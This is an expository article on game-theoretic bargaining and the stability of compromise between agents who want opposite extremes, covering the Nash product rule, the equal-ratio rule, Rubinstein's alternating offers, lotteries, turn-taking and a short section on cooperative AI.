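# Stability of compromise between agents who want opposite extremes

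## What a stable compromise is

Two agents want opposite extremes when the outcome one likes best is the one the other likes least. A compromise is an outcome that both rank somewhere between best and worst. The agents may be people, parties, states or computer programs. Economists and political scientists have long studied when such agents reach a compromise and when it lasts, and some artificial intelligence researchers now study the same questions in software.

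The smallest case has three options. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, describe a couple choosing a restaurant. Agent 1 prefers the Italian restaurant (A) to the English one (B), and the English one to the Chinese one (C). Agent 2 has the reverse order. A and C are the extremes, and B is the compromise. Whether the couple should choose B depends on how much each of them likes it, which the rankings don't show. If both like B nearly as much as their favourite, they should go there. If both find it nearly as bad as their last choice, they might do better to toss a coin between A and C.

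A utility is a number for how much an agent likes an outcome. Börgers and Postl set the utility of each agent's favourite at 1 and of its worst option at 0, so only the utility of B, the middle value t, can vary. Agent 1's t is the probability p at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. For example, someone who would give up the English restaurant only for at least a 70 per cent chance of the Italian one has t = 0.7. The two agents can have different middle values, and in Börgers and Postl's model each knows only its own, which tempts both to understate it.

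Many disputes have more than three possible outcomes (a tax rate, a border, a closing date). Let the policy x be any number from 0 to 1. Agent 1 wants x = 1 and has utility x^a; agent 2 wants x = 0 and has utility (1−x)^a. At the midpoint, x = 1/2, each of them gets t = (1/2)^a. The exponent a fixes the shape of the preferences:

- With a = 0.5, t is 0.707. The first half of the way from an agent's worst policy to its best already brings 71 per cent of the value.
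- With a = 1, every step counts the same and t is 0.5.
- With a = 2, t is 0.25. Three quarters of the value lie in the second half of the way, close to the agent's favourite.

Börgers and Postl add the two agents' utilities with equal weights, which makes B the best choice whenever the two middle values sum to more than 1. But the scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, and it doesn't guarantee that a gain of 0.1 means as much to one agent as to the other. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, therefore score a policy, for each agent, by the share of all possible policies that the agent likes no better than that one. They define the compromise as the policy whose lower score is as high as possible. If all policies on the line count equally, x scores x for agent 1 and 1−x for agent 2 whatever the value of a, so the compromise is the midpoint. If half of the weight is on policies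 above 0.8, the same rule picks 0.8. The location of the compromise therefore depends partly on how policies are counted, while t measures how much the agents value the compromise once it has been located.

### The working vocabulary

An outcome is efficient when no other outcome makes one agent better off and none worse off. Every policy on the line is efficient in this sense, the extremes included, because any move that helps one agent hurts the other. Efficiency excludes waste and leaves the division open. (Coin tosses complicate this. With a = 2 a fair toss between the extremes is worth 0.5 to each agent and the midpoint only 0.25.)

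What counts as waste depends on the disagreement point, the utilities the agents get if they reach no agreement. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses a house sale. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. They rank the prices in between in opposite orders, yet both lose if no sale happens. The £20,000 between their limits is the surplus, the amount they gain together by agreeing. Muthoo then supposes that the housing market may pick up and end the talks, in which case Aruna would gain £3,000 by selling to someone else and Mohan would gain £7,000 by buying a different house. Given these alternatives, they can agree only on a price between £53,000 and £63,000. The halfway price drops from £60,000 to £58,000, although neither has changed how much they value the house.

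An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose each agent writes a policy on a slip of paper. That policy takes effect if the slips match, and both agents get 0 if they differ. If either agent writes 0.3, the other can do no better than to write 0.3 too, so 0.3 is an equilibrium. But 0.5 and 0.9 are also equilibria. Schelling (1956) described the same difficulty in ordinary haggling in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He wrote that "there is no resting place," because at any bargain within the range both sides would accept, at least one side would have taken less and the other side knows it.

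Some equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose a = 1, agent 1 makes a single offer, and a refusal leaves both agents with 0. Agent 2 announces that it will refuse any policy above 0.2. If agent 1 believes this, it offers 0.2, and neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. But if agent 1 offered 0.5 anyway, agent 2 would accept 0.5 rather than get nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone after any history of play, including histories the agents never expected to reach.

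The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a midpoint worth 0.5 today is worth 0.45 if it comes one period later and 0.405 after two, so delay leaves both sides worse off. Muthoo points out that without such a loss, each side could repeat its most favourable demand forever, and the talks would probably end in deadlock.

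Finally, a commitment is a step that removes one's later freedom to accept less or act otherwise, or makes using it costly. Schelling's example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than that, with $5,000 to forfeit if he does. Any price above $16,000 now costs him more than $21,000 in all, so his refusal to go higher is simply true. If the seller can see the bet, she must take $16,000 or keep her house. (She might also pay the third party to call the bet off, as Schelling notes.)

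### Four meanings of "stable"

People mean different things by a stable compromise. Often they mean that no agent gains by departing from it alone. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, or for a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the agents' threats must also be credible. It is the minimum requirement for a deal without an outside enforcer, and a great many divisions meet it, as the slips-of-paper example shows.

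Under a stricter definition, a compromise is stable only if no group can gain by leaving it together. With two agents, the only group is the pair, so this condition adds little beyond efficiency. It matters more with three agents. If they share a pie equally and a majority can redivide it, any two of them can take the whole pie and raise their shares from a third to a half each.

A deal that repeats over time needs a punishment for cheating, but after an agent cheats, the parties may prefer to skip the punishment. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not jointly want to cancel its punishments.

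In the last sense, a compromise is stable if it survives shifts in power and new information. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul study two parties that must divide a fixed pie in every period. Whichever party holds power has the final word, and power moves between them. A division that suits the stronger party now must therefore remain acceptable to whoever is stronger later. Beliefs about power can matter as much as actual power. In *Agenda-Setter Power Dynamics*, Bowen, Hwang and Krasa (2020) model a player who makes proposals and can try to force her favourite policy through if the other player refuses. Neither player knows exactly how likely she is to succeed. They compromise only while they believe her power is moderate. If they come to believe she is very strong or very weak, the result is gridlock, even if their preferences stay the same.

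Private information causes a related problem. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) give an example of an efficient decision rule, meaning one that is as good as any rule can be when people might lie, yet everyone involved may vote to reject it. They call a rule durable if it can withstand such a vote, and prove that some efficient rules are durable.

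### One deal, several verdicts

A compromise can be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show this with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each of two agents either cooperates or cheats. The agents play it again and again, and in each period they receive these payoffs (agent 1's first):

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 cheats |
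|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent 1 cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent's best outcome is to cheat while the other cooperates, which is the other's worst outcome. Mutual cooperation lies between these extremes, with a value of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If the deal fails, both agents cheat.

Suppose the agents agree to cooperate and to answer any cheating with mutual cheating forever. Cooperation brings each agent an average of 2 per period. An agent that cheats gets 3 once and 0 from then on, which is a discounted average of 3(1−δ). So neither agent gains by cheating as long as δ is at least 1/3. Neither does better by abandoning the punishment alone, because cooperating against a cheater brings −1 instead of 0, so the agreement is subgame-perfect.

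Farrell and Maskin doubt that the deal would hold. Endless mutual cheating hurts the innocent agent exactly as much as the guilty one, so if the two can talk, either can propose to forget the cheating and go back to 2 each, and the other would agree. An agent that expects this pardon will cheat in the first place. The deal therefore survives departures by one agent only if the agents can't renegotiate its punishments.

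The agents can fix this by choosing a different punishment. The offender cooperates for one period while the injured agent cheats, and then both return to cooperation. The injured agent earns 3 during that period, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment. The offender loses 1, but if it refuses, it gets 0 and faces the same punishment in the next period. With δ = 0.5, accepting is worth 0.5 to the offender and refusing 0.25, while cheating in the first place is worth 1.75, less than the 2 from honest cooperation. The same holds for every δ from 1/3 upwards, so in this game the agents lose nothing by insisting on punishments they would actually carry out. In their reply *Renegotiation*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) report that van Damme had shown that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect. *A Note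 on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2019) later gave a counterexample to one step in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their conditions for games in general, and replaced it with a proof from slightly stronger assumptions. The calculation above does not depend on that step.

Even the repaired deal can break down if power shifts. If δ stays at 0.5 but agent 1 grows stronger, cheating a cooperative partner might bring it 5 instead of 3. Cheating once and getting 0 ever after would then be worth 2.5 to it, while cooperating would be worth 2. Agent 2 could not threaten a harsher punishment, because agent 1 can always secure 0 by cheating in every period. Steady mutual cooperation would therefore end, although it would have lasted indefinitely under the old payoffs.

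### The question in cooperative AI

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field on how machines and people can find ways to improve their joint welfare. They expect software agents to often act for particular people, their principals, whose aims may conflict. Work on AI alignment mostly concerns whether a machine does what its principal wants. Cooperative AI addresses the problem that remains when two agents each serve their principals faithfully but the principals want different things. They thought that machine learning had prepared poorly for this problem. Many of its famous results came from games such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to agree on.

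Software may also be able to bind itself in ways that people find hard. Schelling noticed that a human negotiator gains strength from instructions he visibly cannot change, but this required special circumstances, such as a board of directors that would not meet again for months. Dafoe and colleagues suggest handing a promise over to a machine, using tamper-resistant hardware or smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. If an agent can credibly promise to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, this removes the prisoner's dilemma in a single round, without repetition or punishment. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that some of the skills useful for cooperation are close to those useful for coercion. For example, a program that can promise to keep to the midpoint can presumably also promise to accept nothing but x = 1.

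## When both sides prefer the middle to a gamble on the extremes

The couple choosing a restaurant could skip the English one and pick between the Italian and the Chinese at random. Let p be the chance of A, agent 1's favourite, and 1−p the chance of C. The lottery is worth p to agent 1 and 1−p to agent 2, so its total value is always 1. The compromise B is worth t1 + t2 in total. With equal weights, B therefore beats every such lottery exactly when t1 + t2 is above 1, which is why Börgers and Postl choose it in that case.

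Each agent considers only its own utility. Agent 1 prefers B to the lottery if t1 is above p, and agent 2 prefers B if t2 is above 1−p. Both prefer B when p is between 1−t2 and t1, which is possible only if t1 + t2 is above 1. If the sum is below 1, both prefer the lottery for any p between t1 and 1−t2.

A sum above 1 doesn't guarantee that both agents prefer B to a fair coin toss. If t1 = 0.8 and t2 = 0.3, the sum is 1.1, but agent 2 prefers the toss, which is worth 0.5 to it. Both prefer B only to lotteries that give A a chance between 70 and 80 per cent. If the alternative to a deal is a fair toss, agent 2 will refuse B. When both agents have the same middle value t, a sum above 1 means that t is above 0.5, so both prefer B to a fair toss.

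### How the shape of preferences matters

On the policy line, a fair coin toss between x = 1 and x = 0 is worth 0.5 to each agent. With a = 0.5, the midpoint is worth 0.707 to each, so both prefer it to the toss, and neither would give it up for a gamble with less than a 71 per cent chance of getting its own way entirely. With a = 1, the midpoint and the toss are worth the same, and with a = 2, both agents prefer the toss.

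The same holds away from the midpoint. A policy x is worth x^a to agent 1 and (1−x)^a to agent 2. A lottery that yields agent 1's favourite with probability x, and agent 2's otherwise, is worth x to agent 1 and 1−x to agent 2. Both prefer the policy if a is below 1 and the lottery if a is above 1. For example, with a = 2, the policy x = 0.2 is worth 0.04 to agent 1 and 0.64 to agent 2, while the matching lottery is worth 0.2 and 0.8.

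An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns, so each further step towards the favourite policy adds less than the one before. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) explains that many agents might be like this because they meet their most important concerns first. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing on equal terms with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Fighting for total control is worth 50 out of 100 to each side. But the welfarists could spare the large animals and keep some of every species, which might give each side about 60 for certain.

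An agent whose a is above 1 is close to all-or-nothing. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and values it by the square of its size. Half the available matter would give it only a quarter of the value, so it prefers an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, likewise doubts that many state leaders have preferred an even gamble on all or nothing to an even split, though he allows that Hitler may have.

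A linear agent (a = 1) is indifferent between the midpoint and the toss, so it will give up the midpoint for a 51 per cent chance of its favourite extreme.

One agent with diminishing returns can be enough for a deal. Suppose agent 1 has a = 0.5 and agent 2 has a = 2. Agent 2 prefers a fair toss to the midpoint, but both agents prefer the policy x = 0.27 to the toss, since it is worth 0.52 to agent 1 and 0.53 to agent 2. Agent 1 in effect accepts a policy closer to agent 2's favourite to avoid the risk of the toss.

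The shape can also change along the line, in which case no single exponent describes it. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager ran a survey experiment on how compromise and war affect a president's approval. They found that in certain conflicts approval depends on ideas of fairness, so a leader seeking approval prefers an equitable division but would rather gamble on war than accept less. Such a leader might accept half of a disputed territory but go to war if offered 40 per cent.

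If the gamble is a fight, the losses from fighting also make compromise more attractive. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average, so even agents with linear utility prefer any split that leaves each of them more than $30. On the policy line with a = 2, a fight with even odds would have to reduce each agent's utility by more than 0.25 before both preferred the midpoint.

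### Substitutes for a bad middle

Agents who dislike the midpoint can still avoid a fight by drawing lots. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) supposes that one side would win a war with probability p and that war would destroy a fraction d of the prize. War is then worth p(1−d) to that side and (1−p)(1−d) to the other, while a lottery with the same odds is worth p and 1−p. Both sides prefer the lottery to war, even if nobody can divide the prize and both like risk. Fearon reports that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

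The agents can also take turns, each setting its favourite policy in alternate periods. The agent that goes first gets a discounted average payoff of 1/(1+δ), and the other gets δ/(1+δ). With δ = 0.9, these payoffs are 0.526 and 0.474, the same as the expected payoffs from a lottery with p = 0.526. Custom may rule out taking turns. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of letting the two candidates alternate. Alternating would have violated too many conventions to work in domestic politics.

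The agents can also divide territory or resources, with each having its own way in its part. If an agent cares only about how much of the land follows its favourite policy, half the land is worth 0.5 to it. With a = 2, that is twice the value of imposing the midpoint everywhere. Division works even better when the agents want different parts. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), people with common-sense ideals get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets almost everything it wants. But division doesn't help Tomasik's brain-builder, which loses three quarters of the value when it loses half the matter.

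Agents with several disputes can trade across them. Suppose there are two issues, each with positions from 0 to 1, and the agents want opposite ends of both. Agent 1 puts weight 0.8 on the first issue and 0.2 on the second, agent 2 has the reverse weights, and both agents' utilities are linear on each issue. If they settle both issues at the midpoint, each gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If each concedes the issue it cares less about, each gets 0.8.

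How much the agents gain from this trade depends on curvature. With a = 2, splitting both issues gives each agent a utility of only 0.25, and a full trade more than triples that. With a = 0.5, splitting gives 0.707 and a full trade still gives 0.8, but both agents can get 0.825 if each stops about 6 per cent short of a full concession on the issue it concedes. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, a full trade would give only 0.6, so agents with a = 0.5 would do better to split.

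Ord's *Moral Trade* gives a small-scale example. Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. Paul stops eating meat, and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone. Superficially similar people can find such trades harder. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both value worship above all but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Annie can gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob. Forethought also expects little gain from trade between moral views that value resources linearly, if each view favors using all resources in one very particular way.

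People often miss trades that would help both sides. Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, cite a study in which only 10 per cent of 90 pairs of negotiators reached an efficient compromise. In another experiment, students who had settled on an inefficient deal didn't want to switch when the experimenters showed them an efficient one.

A possible reason appears in their own stylised case, in which a union negotiates over salary and the number of widgets its members must make to earn a bonus. The union is indifferent between a salary of $5,200 with a bonus after 1,800 widgets and a salary of $6,100 with a bonus after 3,500. Its analyst recommends offering the higher salary and threshold, because the other offer is inefficient under any plausible management preferences. The senior negotiator offers the lower salary and threshold anyway,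 because it looks like a large concession on salary and leaves room for later offers that please management without leaving the union worse off.

### What the substitutes need in order to last

Suppose either agent can reopen any deal by starting a fight. Each side wins with probability 0.5, and the fight destroys a fifth of the value of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. A deal holds without enforcement if neither agent ever expects less than 0.4 from keeping it. The table uses δ = 0.9.

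| Deal | Value at the start (agent 1, agent 2) | Lowest value to either agent later on |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, a = 0.5 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Midpoint, a = 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint, a = 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Turns of one period | 0.526, 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Turns of four periods | 0.604, 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Half the territory each | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
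| Trade of two issues, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |

Before the toss, both agents prefer the coin to a fight. Once it has landed, the loser has nothing and can get 0.4 by fighting. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. He concludes that deals both sides prefer to fighting exist even when the prize can't be divided, and that states fail to reach them because they can't commit to honouring the result.

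A middle policy keeps its value to each agent over time, so neither gains a new reason to fight, as the loser of a lottery does. With a = 2, the midpoint also fails without enforcement, but a penalty slightly above 0.15 for reopening it would be enough, while the lottery needs a penalty above 0.4. All-or-nothing agents may therefore have to choose between the midpoint, which is easier to enforce, and the lottery, which they prefer. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would make lotteries much more useful.

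Turn-taking needs less enforcement than a lottery, because the agent that steps down will get another turn. In this example, the agents keep to turns of up to three periods without any penalty. But this assumes holding power gives no advantage in a fight. If the agent in power would win with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, fighting would be worth 0.48 to it, slightly more than the 0.474 it expects from handing over power after one period.

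A division of territory leaves each agent in possession of its part, so nobody has to hand anything over later, but each side must be able to watch and defend the boundary. A trade across issues is most fragile when one agent has to concede first and can't take the concession back, because the other can then keep both issues and get 1 instead of 0.8. The trade also depends on the agents' weights staying different. If agent 1's weight on the issue it won fell to 0.4, the trade would be worth only 0.4 to it, and it would rather split both issues for 0.5.

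### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

Critics object to adding t1 to t2 because the agents' choices don't determine an exchange rate between their utilities. The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* calls maximising total utility, taken literally, a "type error".

If both middle values are 0.6, B totals 1.2 and each extreme totals 1. Rescaling agent 1's utilities to run from 0 to 2 changes none of its choices, but B then totals 1.8 and A totals 2, so agent 1's favourite now has the highest total. Giving agent 1 twice agent 2's weight in Börgers and Postl's rule has the same effect.

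The change of scale doesn't affect how each agent ranks its own options. Agent 1 now values B at 1.2 and a fair toss at 1, so it still prefers B. With a = 2, both agents still prefer the toss to the midpoint, and in the two-issue example both still prefer the trade to splitting. The sum t1 + t2 also keeps part of its meaning, because each t comes from one agent's own choices between B and lotteries. If the sum is below 1, there is a lottery that both would accept in place of B. If it is above 1, this means only that no lottery over the extremes would suit both agents better than B, and no such lottery would suit both better than A or C either.

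The 0-to-1 scale has some theoretical support. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice lead to only one method, which is to put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them. Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, derives a similar rule, which divides each person's utility by the most that person could get. With two agents, this scaling treats getting everything as equally valuable whichever agent gets it. Someone who thinks that agent 1 has far more at stake can reasonably reject that.

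The method also lets an option that nobody would choose affect the result. Suppose both middle values are 0.4, so that B totals 0.8 and the Italian and Chinese restaurants tie at 1. Then a fourth restaurant opens. Agent 1 finds it as far below the Chinese as the Chinese is below the Italian, and agent 2 likes it as much as the English one. Agent 1's scale now has to extend down to the new restaurant, which raises agent 1's value for the Chinese one from 0 to 0.5. The Chinese restaurant's total rises to 1.5, and it wins. Comparisons within each agent are a safer guide to whether a compromise will last, since an agent that does badly from a deal has no reason to keep it for the sake of the total.

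Money can provide a common measure if both agents value it linearly. Suppose the policy is now x = 0, agent 1 would pay $900 to move it to x = 1, and agent 2 would accept the move for anything above $300. If agent 1 pays $600, each gains $300, and they need no middle policy. Fearon notes that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But Börgers and Postl leave payments out of their model because spouses and voters rarely pay one another, and Tomasik points to evidence that offering people money for something they hold sacred makes them less willing to compromise. They seem more willing to trade one sacred value for another.

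## How bargaining models pick a compromise

Two agents who would both rather agree than fail still have to choose among many possible agreements. If failure is worth 0 to each, both prefer every policy strictly between x = 0 and x = 1 to failure. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recalls that economists long attributed the choice to a vague "bargaining ability" that their theories couldn't describe. In 1950, John Nash showed that a few assumptions are enough to single out one agreement.

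### The product rule

Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), started from the pairs of utilities that the agents can reach by agreeing and from the disagreement point. He then imposed four conditions on the choice, which Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, lists as follows:

- Efficiency: the chosen agreement wastes nothing.
- Symmetry: swapping the agents' labels makes no difference, so agents in identical positions do equally well.
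- Invariance: the units in which each agent's utility is measured make no difference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the agreement with the highest value of (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), where u1 and u2 are the agents' utilities from the agreement, and d1 and d2 are their utilities if they fail to agree. Economists call the result the Nash bargaining solution.

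Using a product avoids the objection to adding utilities. Doubling all of agent 1's utilities doubles the product for every agreement, so the agreement with the highest product stays the same.

On the policy line, with failure worth 0 to each, the product is x^a1 × (1−x)^a2, where a1 and a2 are the agents' exponents. A small increase in x raises the first factor at the proportional rate a1/x and lowers the second at the rate a2/(1−x). The product is highest where these rates are equal, which gives

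x = a1/(a1 + a2).

If both agents have the same exponent, the rule selects the midpoint. If a1 = 0.5 and a2 = 1, it selects x = 1/3, which is worth 0.577 to agent 1 and 0.667 to agent 2.

Agent 1 does worse because of its diminishing returns. An idea from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, which Binmore and colleagues discuss, helps explain why. Suppose agent 1 proposes the midpoint and agent 2 proposes 1/3. Agent 1 values these policies at 0.707 and 0.577, so it will hold out for the midpoint only if the chance of ending up with nothing is below 18 per cent. Agent 2 values them at 0.5 and 0.667, so it will accept a risk of up to 25 per cent. If the agent that tolerates less risk gives way, agent 1 concedes. For any two proposals, this rule selects the one with the higher product of the two agents' values.

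The formula for x assumes that neither exponent is above 1. If both are 2, the midpoint gives a product of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, while a fair coin toss between the extremes gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The product rule therefore selects the coin toss if the agents can agree on lotteries.

The disagreement point matters as much as curvature. If both agents have linear utility and failure to agree is worth 0.4 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2, the product (x − 0.4)(1 − x) is highest at x = 0.7. Each agent gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the 0.6 surplus. In general, linear agents with disagreement payoffs d1 and d2 end up at x = (1 + d1 − d2)/2, so agent 1 gains as much from making failure worse for agent 2 as from making it better for itself.

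### The equal-ratio rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution. Their rule gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. If a1 = 0.5 and a2 = 1, the largest possible gain is 1 for each agent, so √x = 1 − x. This gives x ≈ 0.382, where both agents get 61.8 per cent of their maximum. Agent 1 still gets less than half of the line, but more than under the product rule.

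Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and invariance, but dropped independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose both agents are linear and a treaty forbids policies above x = 0.6. The product rule still selects 0.5, since the treaty removes only policies that the agents wouldn't have chosen. But agent 1's highest possible utility is now 0.6, so their equal-ratio rule requires x/0.6 = 1 − x, and the policy drops to 0.375.

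They replaced the dropped axiom with the requirement that an agent should not lose when its opportunities improve. If agent 2 can get more than before at every level of utility for agent 1, then agent 2 should not end up worse off.

The product rule can violate this. Suppose the English restaurant (B) from the first section is worth 0.75 to each agent. Both rules select it. Then a fourth restaurant opens, worth 0.95 to agent 1 and 0.7 to agent 2. For any utility between 0 and 1 for agent 1, lotteries over all four restaurants can now give agent 2 more than before. Yet the product rule switches to the new restaurant, and agent 2's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The equal-ratio rule selects an 80 per cent chance of the new restaurant and a 20 per cent chance of agent 2's favourite, which is worth 0.76 to each agent.

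Neither axiom is clearly right, and agents may disagree about which rule is fair.

### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which Binmore and colleagues set out in detail, includes the bargaining process that both rules leave out. Agent 1 proposes a policy. Agent 2 either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes its own proposal one period later. They continue to take turns, with no limit on the number of rounds. Suppose both agents have linear utility, discount factors δ1 and δ2, and a payoff of 0 if they never agree.

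Suppose agent 1 always proposes x and agent 2 always proposes y. By refusing x, agent 2 can get 1 − y one period later, so it accepts x only if 1 − x is at least δ2(1 − y). Agent 1 asks for as much as agent 2 will accept, so

1 − x = δ2(1 − y).

In the same way, agent 2 offers agent 1 just enough to stop it from waiting:

y = δ1x.

Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

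If both discount factors are 0.9, agent 1 gets 0.526 and agent 2 gets 0.474, because agent 1 makes the first offer. If agent 1 is more patient, with δ1 = 0.95 against δ2 = 0.9, it gets 0.690. It would still get 0.655 if agent 2 made the first offer, so patience matters more here than going first.

Could the agents end up elsewhere by using more complicated strategies? A proof by Shaked and Sutton rules this out. Let m be the least that agent 1 gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it opens, and M the most that agent 2 gets when it opens. Agent 2 can't expect more than δ2M from refusing, so agent 1 can secure at least 1 − δ2M. When agent 2 opens, agent 1 can refuse and get at least δ1m, so M is at most 1 − δ1m. Together these bounds mean that m is at least (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). The mirror image of the argument shows that agent 1 can't get more than this either. The agents therefore agree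 at once, on a single policy. (With three or more agents, this uniqueness disappears.)

The compromise disappears if each round of delay makes an agent lose a fixed amount instead of a fraction of its share. Suppose agent 1 loses 0.01 per round and agent 2 loses 0.02. If agent 1 makes the first offer, it gets everything. If these losses are swapped, agent 1 gets only 0.01. With equal losses there are many equilibria, and if the losses are small, some of them involve delay.

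### Why faster offers lead back to the product rule

Let both agents have the same discount factor δ, and let a1 = 0.5 and a2 = 1 again. The two conditions become √y = δ√x and 1 − x = δ(1 − y), so x = 1/(1 + δ + δ²). The table shows the proposals approaching 1/3, the policy that the product rule selects, as δ approaches 1.

| δ | Agent 1's proposal | Agent 2's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.369 | 0.299 |
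| 0.99 | 0.337 | 0.330 |
| Approaching 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each agent gets δ times as much utility from the other's proposal as from its own, so the product of the two agents' utilities is the same for both proposals. The policy that maximizes this product lies between the two proposals, and both approach it as the time between offers shrinks.

If the agents differ in patience, the compromise they approach as the time between offers shrinks favours the more patient one. For agents with linear utility and fixed discount factors of δ1 = 0.95 and δ2 = 0.9 per unit of time, the limit is x = 0.673.

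Binmore and colleagues also describe a version in which the agents don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk that an outside event ends the talks for good. The exponents then measure attitudes to risk, as in Nash's theory, and the disagreement point is what the agents get after a breakdown. If a breakdown leaves agent 1 with 0.4 and agent 2 with 0, the agreement between linear agents approaches x = 0.7 as the risk per round shrinks.

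### When nothing can be divided

Now suppose the agents can propose only A, B or C and can't use lotteries. They have the same discount factor δ and the same middle value t.

If t is above δ, B is the only subgame-perfect outcome. An agent that is offered B accepts it, because B is worth t now, while refusing can bring at most the agent's favourite one period later, which is worth δ. Since B is always accepted, an agent can refuse its worst option and get B in the next period, so it never accepts its worst option. A proposer that asks for its favourite is therefore refused and can then get at most δ, so it proposes B and gets t.

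If t is below δ, the extremes also become possible. Suppose agent 1 always proposes A and accepts nothing else, while agent 2 always proposes A and accepts anything. If agent 2 offered B, agent 1 would refuse, because A in the next period is worth δ to it and B now is worth only t. Agent 2 gets 0 whatever it does, so it can't gain by resisting. The mirror image of these strategies leads to C. B remains possible if both agents always propose it and refuse their worst option.

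In *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) prove a general version of the second result. In their model, two players divide a sum of money that comes in indivisible units. If the unit is half of the sum, each player can get only all, half or none of it, and the condition in their theorem reduces to t < δ. Every efficient division is then a subgame-perfect outcome. They assume that returns don't increase, so t is at least 0.5, but the strategies above also work for lower values of t. They also prove that agreement can come after any number of refusals.

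With a divisible pie, agent 2 could get agent 1 to accept slightly less than the extreme. If δ = 0.9, agent 1 would accept x = 0.95 today rather than wait a period for x = 1, because waiting is worth only 0.9. With three options, the next option below 1 is t, and agent 1 would reject t = 0.7 because it is worth less than waiting. Faster offers make compromise harder in this case, because they push δ towards 1 and so eventually above any t. In a divisible problem, faster offers bring equally patient agents with linear utility closer to the midpoint.

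Lotteries can restore the compromise. With t = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, agent 1 would open by offering a 93 per cent chance of B and a 7 per cent chance of A, and agent 2 would accept. This lottery is worth 0.722 to agent 1 and 0.649 to agent 2.

Money has the same problem in principle, since nobody can pay half a cent. Van Damme and colleagues calculate that with 10 per cent annual interest and one-minute rounds, two risk-neutral players could end up with any division of $50,000. They call Rubinstein's model unbalanced because it includes the tiny loss from a minute's delay but leaves out the equally tiny cent. However, they also show that for a fixed δ, the possible outcomes converge to Rubinstein's as the smallest unit of money shrinks. Binmore and colleagues think that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience, which would favour Rubinstein's result. That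 defence doesn't apply to a choice among three restaurants or two heirs to a throne, where the options can't be divided more finely.

### Outside options

An agent may be able to leave the talks and take something else. In the alternating-offers model, this outside option matters only if it is better than what the agent expects from staying. Binmore and colleagues note that economists modeling wage talks often treat the outside option as the disagreement point instead.

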